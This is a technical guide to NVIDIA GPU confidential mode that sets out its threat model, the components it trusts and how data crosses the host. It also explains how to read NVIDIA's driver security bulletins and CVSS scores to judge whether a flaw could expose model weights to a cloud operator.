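# Security flaws in GPU drivers, firmware and management software, and their effect on confidential computing

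## What GPU confidential mode protects and which components it trusts

A data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU) does most of the arithmetic when an AI model trains or answers questions. Many companies rent GPUs from a cloud operator, whose administrators control the hypervisor, the host software that runs customers' virtual machines and keeps them apart. Through the hypervisor, they can ordinarily read the data in a virtual machine's memory and on the GPU attached to it. Encrypting data on disk and on the network does not prevent this, because a processor normally has to hold data unencrypted while it computes.

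Confidential computing is meant to use hardware to hide a virtual machine's data and code from the host and its operator. On recent server processors, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX create a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the hypervisor. NVIDIA introduced a GPU setting for the same purpose, called confidential mode, in 2023 with the H100, a Hopper-generation chip, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. Confidential mode works only alongside a CPU that has SEV-SNP or TDX.

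A company that serves its language model from a rented GPU may trust the operator to keep the machine running, but not to leave the model's weights alone. The weights are the numbers that training produced, and anyone who copies them has the model. NVIDIA lists protecting them as a main use of GPU confidential mode, in which the weights arrive encrypted and software decrypts them only inside the protected environment.

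### The threat model

GPU confidential mode is meant to protect against the host's operator, who is a very strong attacker. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs NVIDIA's largely undocumented design by instrumenting its drivers on an H100. It assumes an adversary who controls the host's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor, and who can watch and alter the traffic between CPU and GPU. The same adversary can replace the GPU's firmware, move a GPU from one virtual machine to another, or work through the management controller, a separate small computer that monitors and updates the server. Flaws that only a host administrator can exploit therefore matter here, even though an ordinary security team might dismiss them.

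NVIDIA's stated goal against this adversary is to prevent the host from reading or altering the code and data in the virtual machine. The company's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), lists software attacks, cryptographic attacks, rollback to older software and replay of old messages as in scope. It also includes "basic" physical attacks, meaning probes on the PCIe bus (the standard link between CPU and GPU) or on the server's memory modules.

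Confidential mode does not protect against denial of service, since the operator can always cut the power. The company would lose its service, but the weights should stay secret because the hypervisor cannot reach the encryption keys, and the hardware destroys them when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

Sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside, are also out of scope. This exclusion matters for the weights, which sit in that memory while the GPU works. NVIDIA considers the H100's on-package memory safe from everyday physical attack tools and does not encrypt it. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips sit outside the processor, does encrypt the traffic to them. NVIDIA's documentation for confidential containers goes further than the white paper. It puts "most physical attacks" out of scope and advises keeping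 hosts in physically secure data centres, where the operator would provide the security.

Confidential mode also doesn't protect against flaws inside the confidential virtual machine. If the company's own inference server has a bug that lets a remote user dump its memory, that user can get the weights.

### From start-up to the first encrypted transfer

The sequence below combines NVIDIA's description with what Gu and colleagues observed on the H100.

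1. **The operator turns the mode on.** The host, or the management controller, writes a persistent setting to the GPU and resets it. The untrusted party performs this step, so the customer has to check later that it really happened.

2. **The GPU boots signed firmware.** A small processor on the chip, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), starts from permanent boot code, which authenticates the firmware that follows. GPU firmware then wipes the device's memory and raises a hardware firewall. The firewall shuts the host out of most control registers and out of the protected region of GPU memory.

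3. **The confidential virtual machine starts and loads its driver.** The operator assigns the whole GPU to the virtual machine, an arrangement known as pass-through. The guest driver, the GPU driver inside the customer's virtual machine, brings with it the GSP firmware. This code runs on the GPU System Processor, a controller inside the GPU that does much of the driver's work. The FSP checks NVIDIA's signature before the controller starts.

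4. **The guest driver and the GPU agree on keys.** They open a session under SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices, and run a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which gives both ends a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot compute. From that secret they derive separate keys for each channel and direction, 44 in all on an H100. Of these, 32 belong to the copy engines that move bulk data.

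5. **The customer checks attestation.** The GPU produces a signed report containing up to 64 measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of its firmware and configuration. The signature traces back to a key that NVIDIA burned into the chip at manufacture. A verifier confirms that NVIDIA has not revoked the device's certificates and compares the measurements with the vendor's reference manifests. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, in case a compromised driver supplies a false one. The CPU issues a report of its own on the virtual machine.

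6. **The company releases the decryption key.** A key server under the company's control sends the key for the weights only if the reports pass. Software in the virtual machine then marks the GPU as ready, and the driver begins to accept work.

When the tenancy ends, the host triggers a reset, and GPU firmware wipes the device again before the next customer gets it.

The company in the example is the relying party, the one that checks the report before handing over a secret. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes this check as typically a one-time event at start-up. A machine that passed on Monday therefore keeps running with the same weights in memory even if a vendor announces a serious flaw on Tuesday. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) recommends regular attestation, but it is up to the relying party to do it.

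### How data crosses the host

The weights are now in the virtual machine's private memory and have to reach the GPU. The CPU blocks the GPU from reading that memory directly, so the driver uses a bounce buffer, a staging area in shared memory that the host can also see. The driver encrypts the data with 256-bit AES-GCM and puts the ciphertext in the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches it, checks its authentication tag and decrypts it into the protected region. The tag check fails if a message has been altered. It also fails if an old message is sent again, because the encryption uses a counter that changes with every message.

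Encryption slows data transfer between the CPU and GPU. NVIDIA measured a rate of roughly 4 gigabytes per second when it introduced confidential mode on the H100. The slowdown matters less when the GPU does a lot of computing per byte it receives. For example, NVIDIA found that throughput fell by 1 to 7.5 per cent on a newer Blackwell system serving a large language model.

Direct encrypted access would remove the need for bounce buffers. It relies on two standards: TDISP, a protocol by which a confidential virtual machine admits a device into its trust boundary, and IDE, which encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support it. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe direct access as an option for Blackwell, but the software did not yet support it. According to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for NVIDIA's 590 driver still list only bounce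 buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell, and Linux first supported PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, in February 2026. Direct access will also expose more memory to a compromised GPU. With bounce buffers, the GPU can reach only the pages that the virtual machine shares, but once admitted through TDISP, the GPU can also read and write private memory.

Gu and colleagues found that the current scheme encrypts the commands between the driver and the GSP firmware but leaves their queue headers readable. A hostile host can use the headers to track activity, and by changing the queue pointers it may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The signals that confirm a memory wipe are also sent unprotected. In a scan of about 4.2 million register locations on the H100, 1,042 still returned non-zero values to the host, and NVIDIA has not published an account of what they all do. None of these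 findings exposed a customer's data, and the researchers reported them to NVIDIA. The bulk transfers that carry the model weights run through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA libraries, so the researchers could only use the keys the software requested to infer how those transfers are protected.

### Which components the isolation relies on

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the isolation to hold. A flaw inside it may expose the weights, while a flaw outside it gives the attacker powers already allowed for in the design. Judging a vulnerability is mostly a matter of finding which row of this table it belongs in.

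| Component | Where it runs | Who controls updates | Does the isolation rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU security firmware and microcode | Host processor | AMD or Intel issues them; the operator installs them | Yes. They protect the virtual machine's memory |
| Guest driver | Inside the confidential virtual machine | The customer, or whoever builds the virtual machine's image | Yes. It negotiates the keys and configures the GPU |
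| GSP firmware | GPU System Processor, inside the GPU | NVIDIA signs it; it normally ships with the guest driver, so the customer's choice of driver decides the version | Yes. It holds session keys and manages the GPU |
| VBIOS, the firmware that initialises the device | Stored on the GPU board | NVIDIA signs it; the operator installs it | Yes |
| Security processors (FSP and SEC2) | Inside the GPU | NVIDIA signs the firmware; the operator installs board updates; the first boot code is permanent | Yes. They check other firmware, support attestation and decrypt some traffic |
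| NVSwitch, the chips that connect GPUs to one another | GPU baseboard | The operator | Single GPU: no. Hopper multi-GPU: yes. Blackwell multi-GPU: much less, because the links carry encrypted traffic |
| vGPU manager, NVIDIA's software for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines | Host | The operator | No. Confidential mode does not support it |
| Management controllers (BMC for the server, HMC for the GPU baseboard) | Separate chips with their own firmware | The operator | No, by design. The GPU blocks their access to customer data |
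| Hypervisor | Host processor | The operator | No. The design treats it as hostile |

Who can fix a flaw depends on the third column. The company can fix its guest driver and GSP firmware by rebuilding its virtual machine, without the operator's help. It has to wait for the operator to fix the VBIOS and the CPU's microcode, and can only refuse to send the weights in the meantime.

A signature on firmware shows that NVIDIA made it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is recent or free of bugs. A signature check may therefore not catch an operator who installs an old signed VBIOS, which is why the version checks in attestation matter.

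The "No" in the last column for management controllers depends on the GPU blocking their access to customer data. A technician who logs in to a controller can normally control the power, update firmware and read data about attached devices. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs close every management path that could reach customer data and leave only anonymous device-health information available. A flaw in how the GPU blocks those paths could let a controller reach customer data.

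The CPU row matters because the confidential virtual machine holds the weights before they reach the GPU and has full rights to configure the device. Anyone who breaks into it has effectively broken the GPU's protection as well. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies of flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX. NVIDIA is also a trusted party because it signs the firmware, issues the device certificates and runs the service that reports which certificates it has revoked.

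### One GPU or several

A large model may not fit on one GPU, and using several together changes what confidential mode protects and which components it trusts. GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection, usually through NVSwitch chips. Whether that traffic is encrypted depends on the hardware generation.

| Hardware | Mode | GPUs in one virtual machine | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic |
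|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Single-GPU pass-through | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Protected PCIe | All 8, with 4 NVSwitches | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Single- or multi-GPU pass-through | 1, or up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Blackwell (RTX PRO 6000) | Single-GPU pass-through | 1 | Encrypted | None |

Protected PCIe mode is the weak spot because someone who can tap the connections between the GPUs can read the data passing over them, which may include pieces of the model. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a reply confirms that a physical attack could compromise this data and calls the design "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security". The reply adds that NVLink is proprietary, that equipment for monitoring it is probably hard to get, and that inserting a probe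 might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. These obstacles are reassuring against a casual thief, but less so against a well-funded intelligence service with access to the building.

As of August 2025, Hopper's multi-GPU mode also could not replace its encryption keys while running, so NVIDIA told users who wanted new keys to restart the virtual machine.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink in hardware, but NVIDIA described the feature before supporting it. NVIDIA's white paper of August 2025 describes eight Blackwell GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, while the release notes from the same month allow only one. A customer later reported a working eight-GPU B200 system with the 590 driver in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential-container software list the configuration as supported from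 May 2026. The release notes for the installed driver are therefore a better guide than the white paper to which mode a system supports.

The evidence for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is still mostly announcements. VentureBeat reported that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized system, encrypts every connection across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. In May 2026, Red Hat (2026), which sells a platform for confidential workloads, still described Rubin support as yet to come. If the design works as announced, the protected domain will grow from one server to a whole rack and contain more firmware.

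Two other settings could mislead a customer. The first is CC-DevTools, a developer variant of confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell. It follows the same workflow but turns on the performance counters that full confidential mode disables because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. Attestation reveals this state, and the GPU fails the check. The second is GPU sharing. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* rules out confidential mode with vGPU and with MIG, which divides one GPU into hardware partitions. A cloud service that rents out a fraction of an NVIDIA GPU is therefore not offering confidential mode on it, whatever protection the CPU provides.

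### How vendors label flaws

When a vendor confirms a flaw in one of these components, it usually publishes a security bulletin that lists the vulnerabilities, the affected versions and the versions that fix them. Each vulnerability has a CVE identifier, made up of the letters CVE, a year and a number, so that everyone can use the same name for it. Most also have a CVSS score, the standard measure of severity, which runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 and above are critical.

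A flaw's severity score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, what privileges the attack requires, and how much it can damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score is lower when an attack requires administrator rights on the host. This is sensible for most users, but a cloud operator has those rights from the start, so a flaw with a medium score can still expose the model weights to the operator. Some flaws can score high even if they only allow an attacker to crash the machine, which the operator could do anyway.

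## How to find and read NVIDIA's security bulletins

NVIDIA's Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) publishes separate bulletins for different products. The "GPU Display Driver" bulletin matters most for confidential mode because it covers the driver that customers install in their virtual machines and the vGPU manager on the host. CUDA, the Triton inference server and complete systems such as DGX Spark have their own bulletins, so anyone assessing a whole deployment has to follow several.

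### Where the bulletins are

NVIDIA officially published its security bulletins only on its Product Security website until October 2025. It then began to also publish "an initial set" on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and promised to keep the website complete.

A second notice, for October 2026, contradicts itself. NVIDIA writes that from 1 October it "will only publish security bulletins on GitHub", but also that all bulletins will stay available on the website, with both sources running "in parallel". The wording is almost the same as in the 2025 notice, except for the year and the change from "publish an initial set of" to "only publish". NVIDIA may have edited the first sentence and forgotten to update the rest.

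Security NEXT's Japanese news report on the bulletin of 30 September, *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), links to NVIDIA's website. The same outlet's report on a bulletin of 24 November, *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026), links to GitHub instead. This doesn't prove that NVIDIA has stopped updating the website, so it is safest to check GitHub first and then the website, which also has older bulletins that NVIDIA is only gradually adding to GitHub.

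The GitHub repository has a folder for each year and, inside it, a folder for each numbered bulletin. NVIDIA provides three formats:

- **Markdown** is plain formatted text for people to read.
- **CSAF**, the Common Security Advisory Framework, is a standard layout that software can process. An operator with thousands of machines can use it to compare installed versions with fixed ones automatically.
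- **CVE Record Format** files hold the details of one vulnerability each, in the layout of the official CVE database.

Other organisations also publish CSAF advisories, which can add useful information. For example, *WID-SEC-W-2025-1638*, CIRCL's copy of a German government advisory on NVIDIA's July 2025 driver flaws, links to later updates from HP and the Linux distributor SUSE.

Subscribing to the bulletins is better than waiting for the CVE database. NVIDIA issued its May 2026 driver bulletin on 19 May, but the CVE records for the flaws it listed appeared on 26 May. In 2025, a record for a flaw in the 24 July bulletin appeared on 2 August. A scanner that relies only on CVE records could miss a new flaw for a week or more.

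### How to read one entry

CVE-2026-24200, from the May 2026 bulletin, is a typical entry. NVIDIA describes it as a "use-after-free for stack memory" in the vGPU manager, meaning that the program keeps using memory after releasing it. An attacker who has gained control of that memory's contents by then may be able to control the program. The description ends with a list of possible results, from denial of service to code execution.

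The weakness class, or CWE number, is a standard category for the type of mistake. For example, use-after-free is CWE-416 and incorrect authorisation is CWE-863. The class helps readers guess what an attacker could do, but not where the attacker has to be.

The CVSS vector, a string of abbreviations, is more useful for that. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24200* gives the vector from NIST, the US standards agency, with a score of 7.0. It begins "AV:L/AC:H", which means a local attack vector and high attack complexity. The table explains every part.

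| Part | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | Local | The attacker must already be able to run something on the system |
| AC, attack complexity | High | The attack depends on conditions the attacker does not fully control |
| PR, privileges required | Low | An ordinary account is enough |
| UI, user interaction | None | Nobody has to be tricked into helping |
| S, scope | Unchanged | The damage stays within the flawed component's own security boundary |
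| C, I, A | High | Confidentiality, integrity and availability could all be lost |

Version 3.1 of the standard assigns a number to each value. With all three kinds of damage rated high, the impact score is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. The score for ease of attack is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85, or 1.05. The sum is 6.92, which CVSS rounds up to 7.0.

The 0.62 means the attack needs only low privileges. If it needed administrator rights, that number would be 0.27 and the score would fall to 6.4, which moves the flaw from high to medium even though the damage is the same. The lower score understates the danger from a cloud operator, who already has administrator rights.

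Readers can also use the formula to infer details of a flaw when a news report gives only the score. A local flaw cannot score above 8.4 unless its scope is "changed", meaning the damage can spread to a component under separate control, such as from a guest to its host. Schock (2026), in *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber*, describes a local flaw from NVIDIA's bulletin of 7 December 2026, CVE-2026-65152, that scores 8.8. Its scope must therefore be "changed", which fits the description that an ordinary user with access to the GPU can alter read-only memory shared with the host.

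Severity ratings can also depend on who gave them, so the source is worth checking. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) rates every flaw in the May 2026 bulletin as low severity, but Vulners' vulnerability database entry, *Security Bulletin* (2026), gives the bulletin's highest score as 8.8.

The last thing to read is the list of affected and fixed versions. NVIDIA maintains several driver branches at once, each named after the first part of its version number. R580, for example, covers drivers whose version numbers start with 580 or one of the next few numbers. The May 2026 fixes for Linux were 595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01. A machine on R580 needs at least 580.159.03, even if its current version number is higher than the fixed one for R535.

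Copies of this list can contain mistakes. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists R580 drivers at "580.159.03 or lower" as affected, but 580.159.03 is the fixed version. The official record for another flaw in the same bulletin, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24193 (GCVE-0-2026-24193)* (2026), lists only versions "prior to" 580.159.03. Such records have become more precise since 2025, when the one for CVE-2025-23276 listed only the branches R535, R570 and R575 and gave no fixed version.

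An installed update may also not be running yet. Schock points out that a new Linux driver takes effect only after someone reloads the kernel module or restarts the machine.

### Driver bulletins since July 2025

The table below starts in July 2025, so it leaves out NVIDIA's driver bulletins from earlier that year. Numbers marked "at least" are minimums because they come from partial lists.

| Date | CVEs | Highest score | In the driver, including its firmware | In vGPU software |
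|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2025 | At least 8 | Not established | At least 7 | At least 1 |
| 9 October 2025 | At least 8 | 8.2 | At least 6 | 1 |
| 28 January 2026 | At least 3 | Not established | At least 2 | At least 1 |
| 19 May 2026 | 14 or 15 | 8.8 | Not established | At least 2 |
| 30 September 2026 | 114 | 9.9 | 98 | 16 |
| 7 December 2026 | 1 | 8.8 | 1 | 0 |

The minimums are needed because *2025 Bulletins*, a convenient but unofficial website that copies the bulletins, leaves out many flaws. Its home page describes the contents as "Filtered CVEs". The site shows four CVEs for July 2025, but Dell's *DSA-2025-241* lists seven driver flaws that affect Dell computers, and GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, lists a vGPU manager flaw that is not among those seven. The site shows six CVEs for October and omits two that the UAE Cyber Security Council lists, one of which has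 the 8.2 score. For January 2026 the site shows two flaws, while Dell's *DSA-2026-015* lists three.

The September 2026 figures come from the press, but they are consistent with one another. Security NEXT counts 98 driver flaws, of which 63 are high and 35 medium. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) gives totals of one critical, 76 high and 37 medium. Subtracting the driver flaws leaves one critical, 13 high and two medium for the vGPU software, which adds up to the reported 16. Security NEXT also says that some of the 98 are in firmware, but not how many.

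The critical flaw, CVE-2026-47574, is in the Linux vGPU manager and has a score of 9.9. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw can get that score only if an attacker can reach it over a network and the damage can cross a security boundary. This is alarming for a cloud that shares GPUs between customers, but confidential mode does not support vGPU.

Some headlines did not make the difference clear. WinFuture's *Nvidia stellt wichtigen Sicherheits-Patch für ältere GeForce-GPUs bereit* (2026) says a single driver for old graphics cards fixes all 114 flaws, but 16 of them are in vGPU software, which a home user would not have.

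The disagreement about May 2026 is much smaller. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counts 14 flaws, and Cybersecurity Help counts 15. Together, the public databases list 13 CVE numbers from this batch: CVE-2026-24187, CVE-2026-24190 to CVE-2026-24201 except CVE-2026-24199, and CVE-2025-33221. The last has a 2025 number because organisations reserve CVE numbers in advance. Counting only numbers that begin with "CVE-2026" would give a total that is one too low. This could explain the gap, but neither publisher explains its count.

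### Why the count jumped in September 2026

The September bulletin has about eight times as many CVEs as the one in May, and nobody has publicly established why. AI-assisted bug finding is an obvious possible cause, but NVIDIA could also have finished a large internal audit, released a backlog, or started assigning separate CVEs to flaws it used to group together.

There is some evidence that the rise goes beyond the GPU driver. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports 18 flaws in two other NVIDIA products in August, and the site's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports 14 in a third in September. Other companies were also releasing very large batches of fixes. According to headlines on the same site that August, one version of Google's Chrome browser had 327 fixes and one of Oracle's monthly updates had more than 900. These figures would fit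 a cause common to the whole industry, such as better AI tools, but they don't show how anyone found the flaws. Without the same companies' earlier counts, they also don't show how unusual the batches were.

NVIDIA's acknowledgements page would be better evidence, because it credits outside finders and lists the CVE numbers each one reported. Someone could match that page against the 114 numbers to see how many of the flaws outsiders reported, then ask those people what tools they used. This would not settle the matter for the remaining flaws, since a missing credit does not prove that NVIDIA found the flaw itself.

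The December bulletin listed only one flaw. Two bulletins are too few to tell whether September's higher count was a one-off or the start of a higher rate. A high count is not necessarily bad for customers, because the flaws existed before they were found, and customers are safer once they are fixed.

### What the entries leave out

The entries usually contain none of the three things that someone renting a GPU to run a secret model would want to know about each flaw.

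The most important question is whether the flaw works in confidential mode. *2025 Bulletins* shows entries for the GPU driver, CUDA, Triton and other products from August to December 2025, and none of them mentions confidential computing. It is also absent from the descriptions of the May 2026 flaws quoted in the public CVE records and from Schock's account of the December 2026 bulletin. These sources don't cover every bulletin, and the unofficial site's filtering could have removed a relevant entry. Anyone can do the full search by downloading the files from the GitHub repository and looking for "confidential computing", "CC mode", "TDX" and "SEV". Searching for "confidential" alone would also match "confidentiality", which is part of CVSS.

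A flaw may affect confidential mode even if the bulletin does not mention that mode. The reader has to work out whether it does from the affected component, the attacker's position and the kind of damage.

NVIDIA's newer bulletins make it harder to tell where an attack starts. In the July 2025, October 2025 and January 2026 bulletins, NVIDIA described vGPU manager flaws that "a malicious guest" could exploit, meaning that the attack came from inside a customer's virtual machine. In May 2026, it described the attacker for CVE-2026-24200 only as "an attacker". NVIDIA also listed affected versions more exactly over this period, so readers can more easily decide what to install from the newer entries, but they have less information for judging whether the isolation has failed.

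Some descriptions are too vague for either purpose. NVD's *CVE-2026-24198 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a Linux driver flaw through which "an advanced attacker" could leak "sensitive memory". Readers can't tell from the description whether that memory might hold a customer's model weights or only harmless driver data.

Entries also tend not to identify which of a GPU's several firmware processors a flaw affects. This matters because a flaw in the FSP, which checks the other firmware, could undermine attestation. NVIDIA's November 2025 bulletin for DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, was more specific and placed a flaw in "SROOT firmware".

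The third omission is how someone found the flaw, though practice varies. According to Schock, the December 2026 bulletin credits Eric Daniels of Modal, a company that rents out GPU computing. Security NEXT's *NVIDIAのネットワークOSに複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA said it had itself found all three flaws listed in an August bulletin on network software. Knowing who found a flaw helps in judging the danger, because an outside finder may publish working attack code, and a finder at a GPU cloud has probably tested the flaw in a setting much like the customer's.

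Because of these gaps, operators ask for advice in public. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, someone responsible for GPU servers at a financial company asks whether patching is mandatory on a network with no outside connection, given that the flaw is local. The answer depends on who has accounts on those servers and what the company is protecting from those users, which the score doesn't measure.

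Reports of real attacks can be just as vague. In December 2026, NHN Cloud, a South Korean provider, disclosed that intruders had used NVIDIA driver flaws to break into its systems. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026) reports that the company did not say which flaws. Until it does, nobody outside the company can match the breach to a bulletin entry.

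### How to check a CVE number

Blogs and automatically written articles sometimes list vulnerabilities that do not exist, or attach a real number to the wrong flaw. A false entry can waste an assessor's time or, worse, discredit a report that relies on it. Checking takes a few minutes:

1. Look up the number in the official CVE database. If there is no published record, do not cite the flaw under that number.
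2. Check that the record names an NVIDIA product and that NVIDIA assigned the number, as it normally does for flaws in its own products.
3. Follow the record's link to the NVIDIA bulletin. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200*, the official record of the flaw in the example above, links to bulletin 5821.
4. Find the number in the bulletin itself, and compare the description with the claim.

A blog post from September 2025 lists a "GPU Firmware Signature Bypass" as CVE-2025-38990. If real, the flaw would be very serious, because NVIDIA's signatures stop an operator from loading altered firmware onto the GPU. But the number does not appear in any of the lists of NVIDIA flaws cited above, where all the 2025 numbers fall between 23276 and 23352 or between 33217 and 33237. This is suspicious but doesn't prove the entry is false, since NVIDIA could hold other numbers. An assessor should leave the flaw out unless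 the official CVE record names an NVIDIA product and links to a bulletin that contains it.

Passing the check shows only that NVIDIA has acknowledged the flaw. The record may still be incomplete. GCVE grades the quality of NVIDIA's CVE records at 65 out of 100, based on 326 records over 180 days.

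## How to judge whether a driver flaw breaks confidential mode

An assessor judging a bulletin entry has to find out whether the flaw would give the cloud operator, or anyone else, access to the model weights. Four questions are enough for most entries, and a reassuring answer to any one of them usually means that the flaw does not expose the weights.

### The four questions

1. **Location: does the flawed code run inside the trusted computing base?** The list of affected products usually shows this. A customer who rents a whole GPU should look for "Tesla", NVIDIA's old brand name for its data-centre GPUs, because that row covers the driver in the customer's virtual machine. The row labelled "Guest driver" is less relevant than it sounds. It covers virtual machines that share a GPU through vGPU, which confidential mode does not support. If the list names only host software, the attacker gains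 control of something that the design already treats as hostile.

2. **Reach: can an attacker allowed by the threat model get to the flaw?** The operator has no account inside the confidential virtual machine, but can change anything in the memory that the machine shares with the host. It therefore matters whether an attack starts with a program inside the machine or with data from outside.

3. **Damage: does success expose data, alter it or only stop the service?** A flaw that can only crash the service does not break the isolation. Altering data can be as bad as leaking it. Someone who can rewrite the driver's memory may be able to make the driver copy secrets to where the host can read them.

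4. **Feature: does confidential mode disable the affected feature?** It excludes vGPU and MIG and turns off performance counters. Other features still work but take a different path. One is Unified Virtual Memory, which gives the CPU and GPU a single address space. Gu and colleagues found that confidential mode encrypts most of its commands and sends them through several new channels. A flaw in the old path may no longer apply, but the new path is more complicated and could have flaws of its own.

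A driver flaw breaks the isolation of confidential mode only if it is in trusted code, an attacker covered by the threat model can reach it, it can do more than cause an outage, and the affected feature stays enabled in confidential mode.

The assessor should also record whether NVIDIA stated each answer, they inferred it from the architecture, or it is unknown. In the cases below, NVIDIA has stated some facts, such as which products a flaw affects, but almost all the verdicts on confidential mode are inferences.

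### Why the CVSS score does not answer them

A CVSS score rates the severity of a flaw on an ordinary system, whose owner trusts the administrator and may worry about an outage as much as a leak. Confidential mode changes how to interpret each part of the CVSS vector.

| Part of the vector | Ordinary system | Flaw in host software | Flaw in the guest driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: local | The attacker needs a foothold on the machine | The operator already has one | The foothold must be inside the virtual machine, where the operator has no account |
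| Privileges required: high | Reassuring | Not reassuring, because the operator has every privilege | Very reassuring, because an administrator of the virtual machine can read the weights anyway |
| Scope: changed | The damage crosses a security boundary, which is worse | Often means that a guest can attack the host, which confidential mode already allows for | Depends on which boundary, and the vector does not specify it |
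| Availability: high | Counts as much as confidentiality | Ignore it | Ignore it |

CVE-2026-24198, the Linux driver flaw that might leak "sensitive memory", shows why the privileges an attacker needs matter. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) describes it as a race condition (a bug that depends on the timing of two operations) that only a privileged local user can exploit. In a virtual machine that belongs to one company, such a user can probably read the weights without exploiting a flaw.

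An assessor can remove the effect of outages from a flaw's score by setting availability to "none" and recalculating. CVE-2026-24201, a flaw in the vGPU manager, has a score of 5.8, with high damage to availability and low damage to confidentiality and integrity, according to GCVE (2026). Without availability, its score drops to 3.6. The score of CVE-2026-24187, a flaw in the Linux driver, drops only from 8.8 to 8.4. This helps separate crashes from leaks, but it doesn't account for where the flaw is, and the vGPU manager flaw would be harmless to confidential mode at any score.

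NVIDIA could publish a score that takes location into account, because the official record format lets a vendor give one flaw several scores, each for a named scenario. In the record for CVE-2026-24187, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, NVIDIA gives only one score, for the scenario "GENERAL".

The EPSS score in the same record has a similar limit. It estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days, and in October 2026 it was about 0.2 per cent for CVE-2026-24187. EPSS relies on evidence of attacks that defenders can observe, and an operator who attacks a customer on the operator's own machines would leave little such evidence.

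### Flaws in the vGPU manager

CVE-2026-47574, the critical vGPU manager flaw from September 2026, does not break confidential mode despite its score of 9.9. The vGPU manager is outside the trusted computing base, and NVIDIA itself states that vGPU and confidential mode do not work together, so this is a strong inference.

The same reasoning applies to every flaw that exists only in the vGPU manager, whatever its severity score. GCVE records that a malicious guest could use CVE-2025-23284 to overflow a buffer and perhaps run code on the host. CVE-2025-23285 lets a guest access resources it should not, but GCVE lists denial of service as the only result. An operator who rents out shared GPUs would treat these flaws very differently, but neither matters to a customer with a confidential virtual machine.

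These flaws could still matter indirectly. A provider might run vGPU customers and confidential customers on the same server, using different GPUs. If a vGPU customer took over the host, it would have the same powers as the operator. Confidential mode should withstand this, but many companies also rely on the operator being a reputable business with a lot to lose, and they can't assume that about an unknown customer on the same server.

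An assessor should read the whole list of affected products before dismissing a flaw. NVIDIA's entry for CVE-2026-24187 lists both the vGPU manager and the Tesla driver, so finding the vGPU manager on a list is not enough to rule out a threat to confidential mode. A flaw is harmless to that mode only if the list does not include the Tesla driver. CVE-2026-24201 meets this condition because its record lists only versions of the vGPU manager.

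### Two routes into the guest driver

The guest driver is a harder case because part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the virtual machine's operating system. Kernel code can read everything in the virtual machine, including the weights and the keys that protect traffic to the GPU. An attacker could reach the driver by two routes.

**The inside route** starts with a low-privilege program in the same virtual machine. For example, a remote user exploits a bug in the company's inference server, gains a limited account, and then uses a driver flaw to become administrator. The company could also have installed the low-privilege program itself. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* points out that downloaded models, packages that a training script pulls in, and AI agents in sandboxes all run on the GPU. ThreatRoundup reports that intruders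 used some driver flaws to break into containers at NHN Cloud.

How much a driver flaw helps an attacker inside the virtual machine depends on what else runs there. If the machine runs a single program that already holds the model weights, an attacker who takes over that program doesn't need a driver flaw to get them. If it runs several users' code in separate containers, the driver may be the only barrier between one user's code and another's data.

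The provider normally cannot start an attack by this route, because it has no program inside the customer's virtual machine. It may have one if the virtual machine was built from the provider's standard image, which may include the provider's monitoring software. Customers who want protection from their provider should leave such software out.

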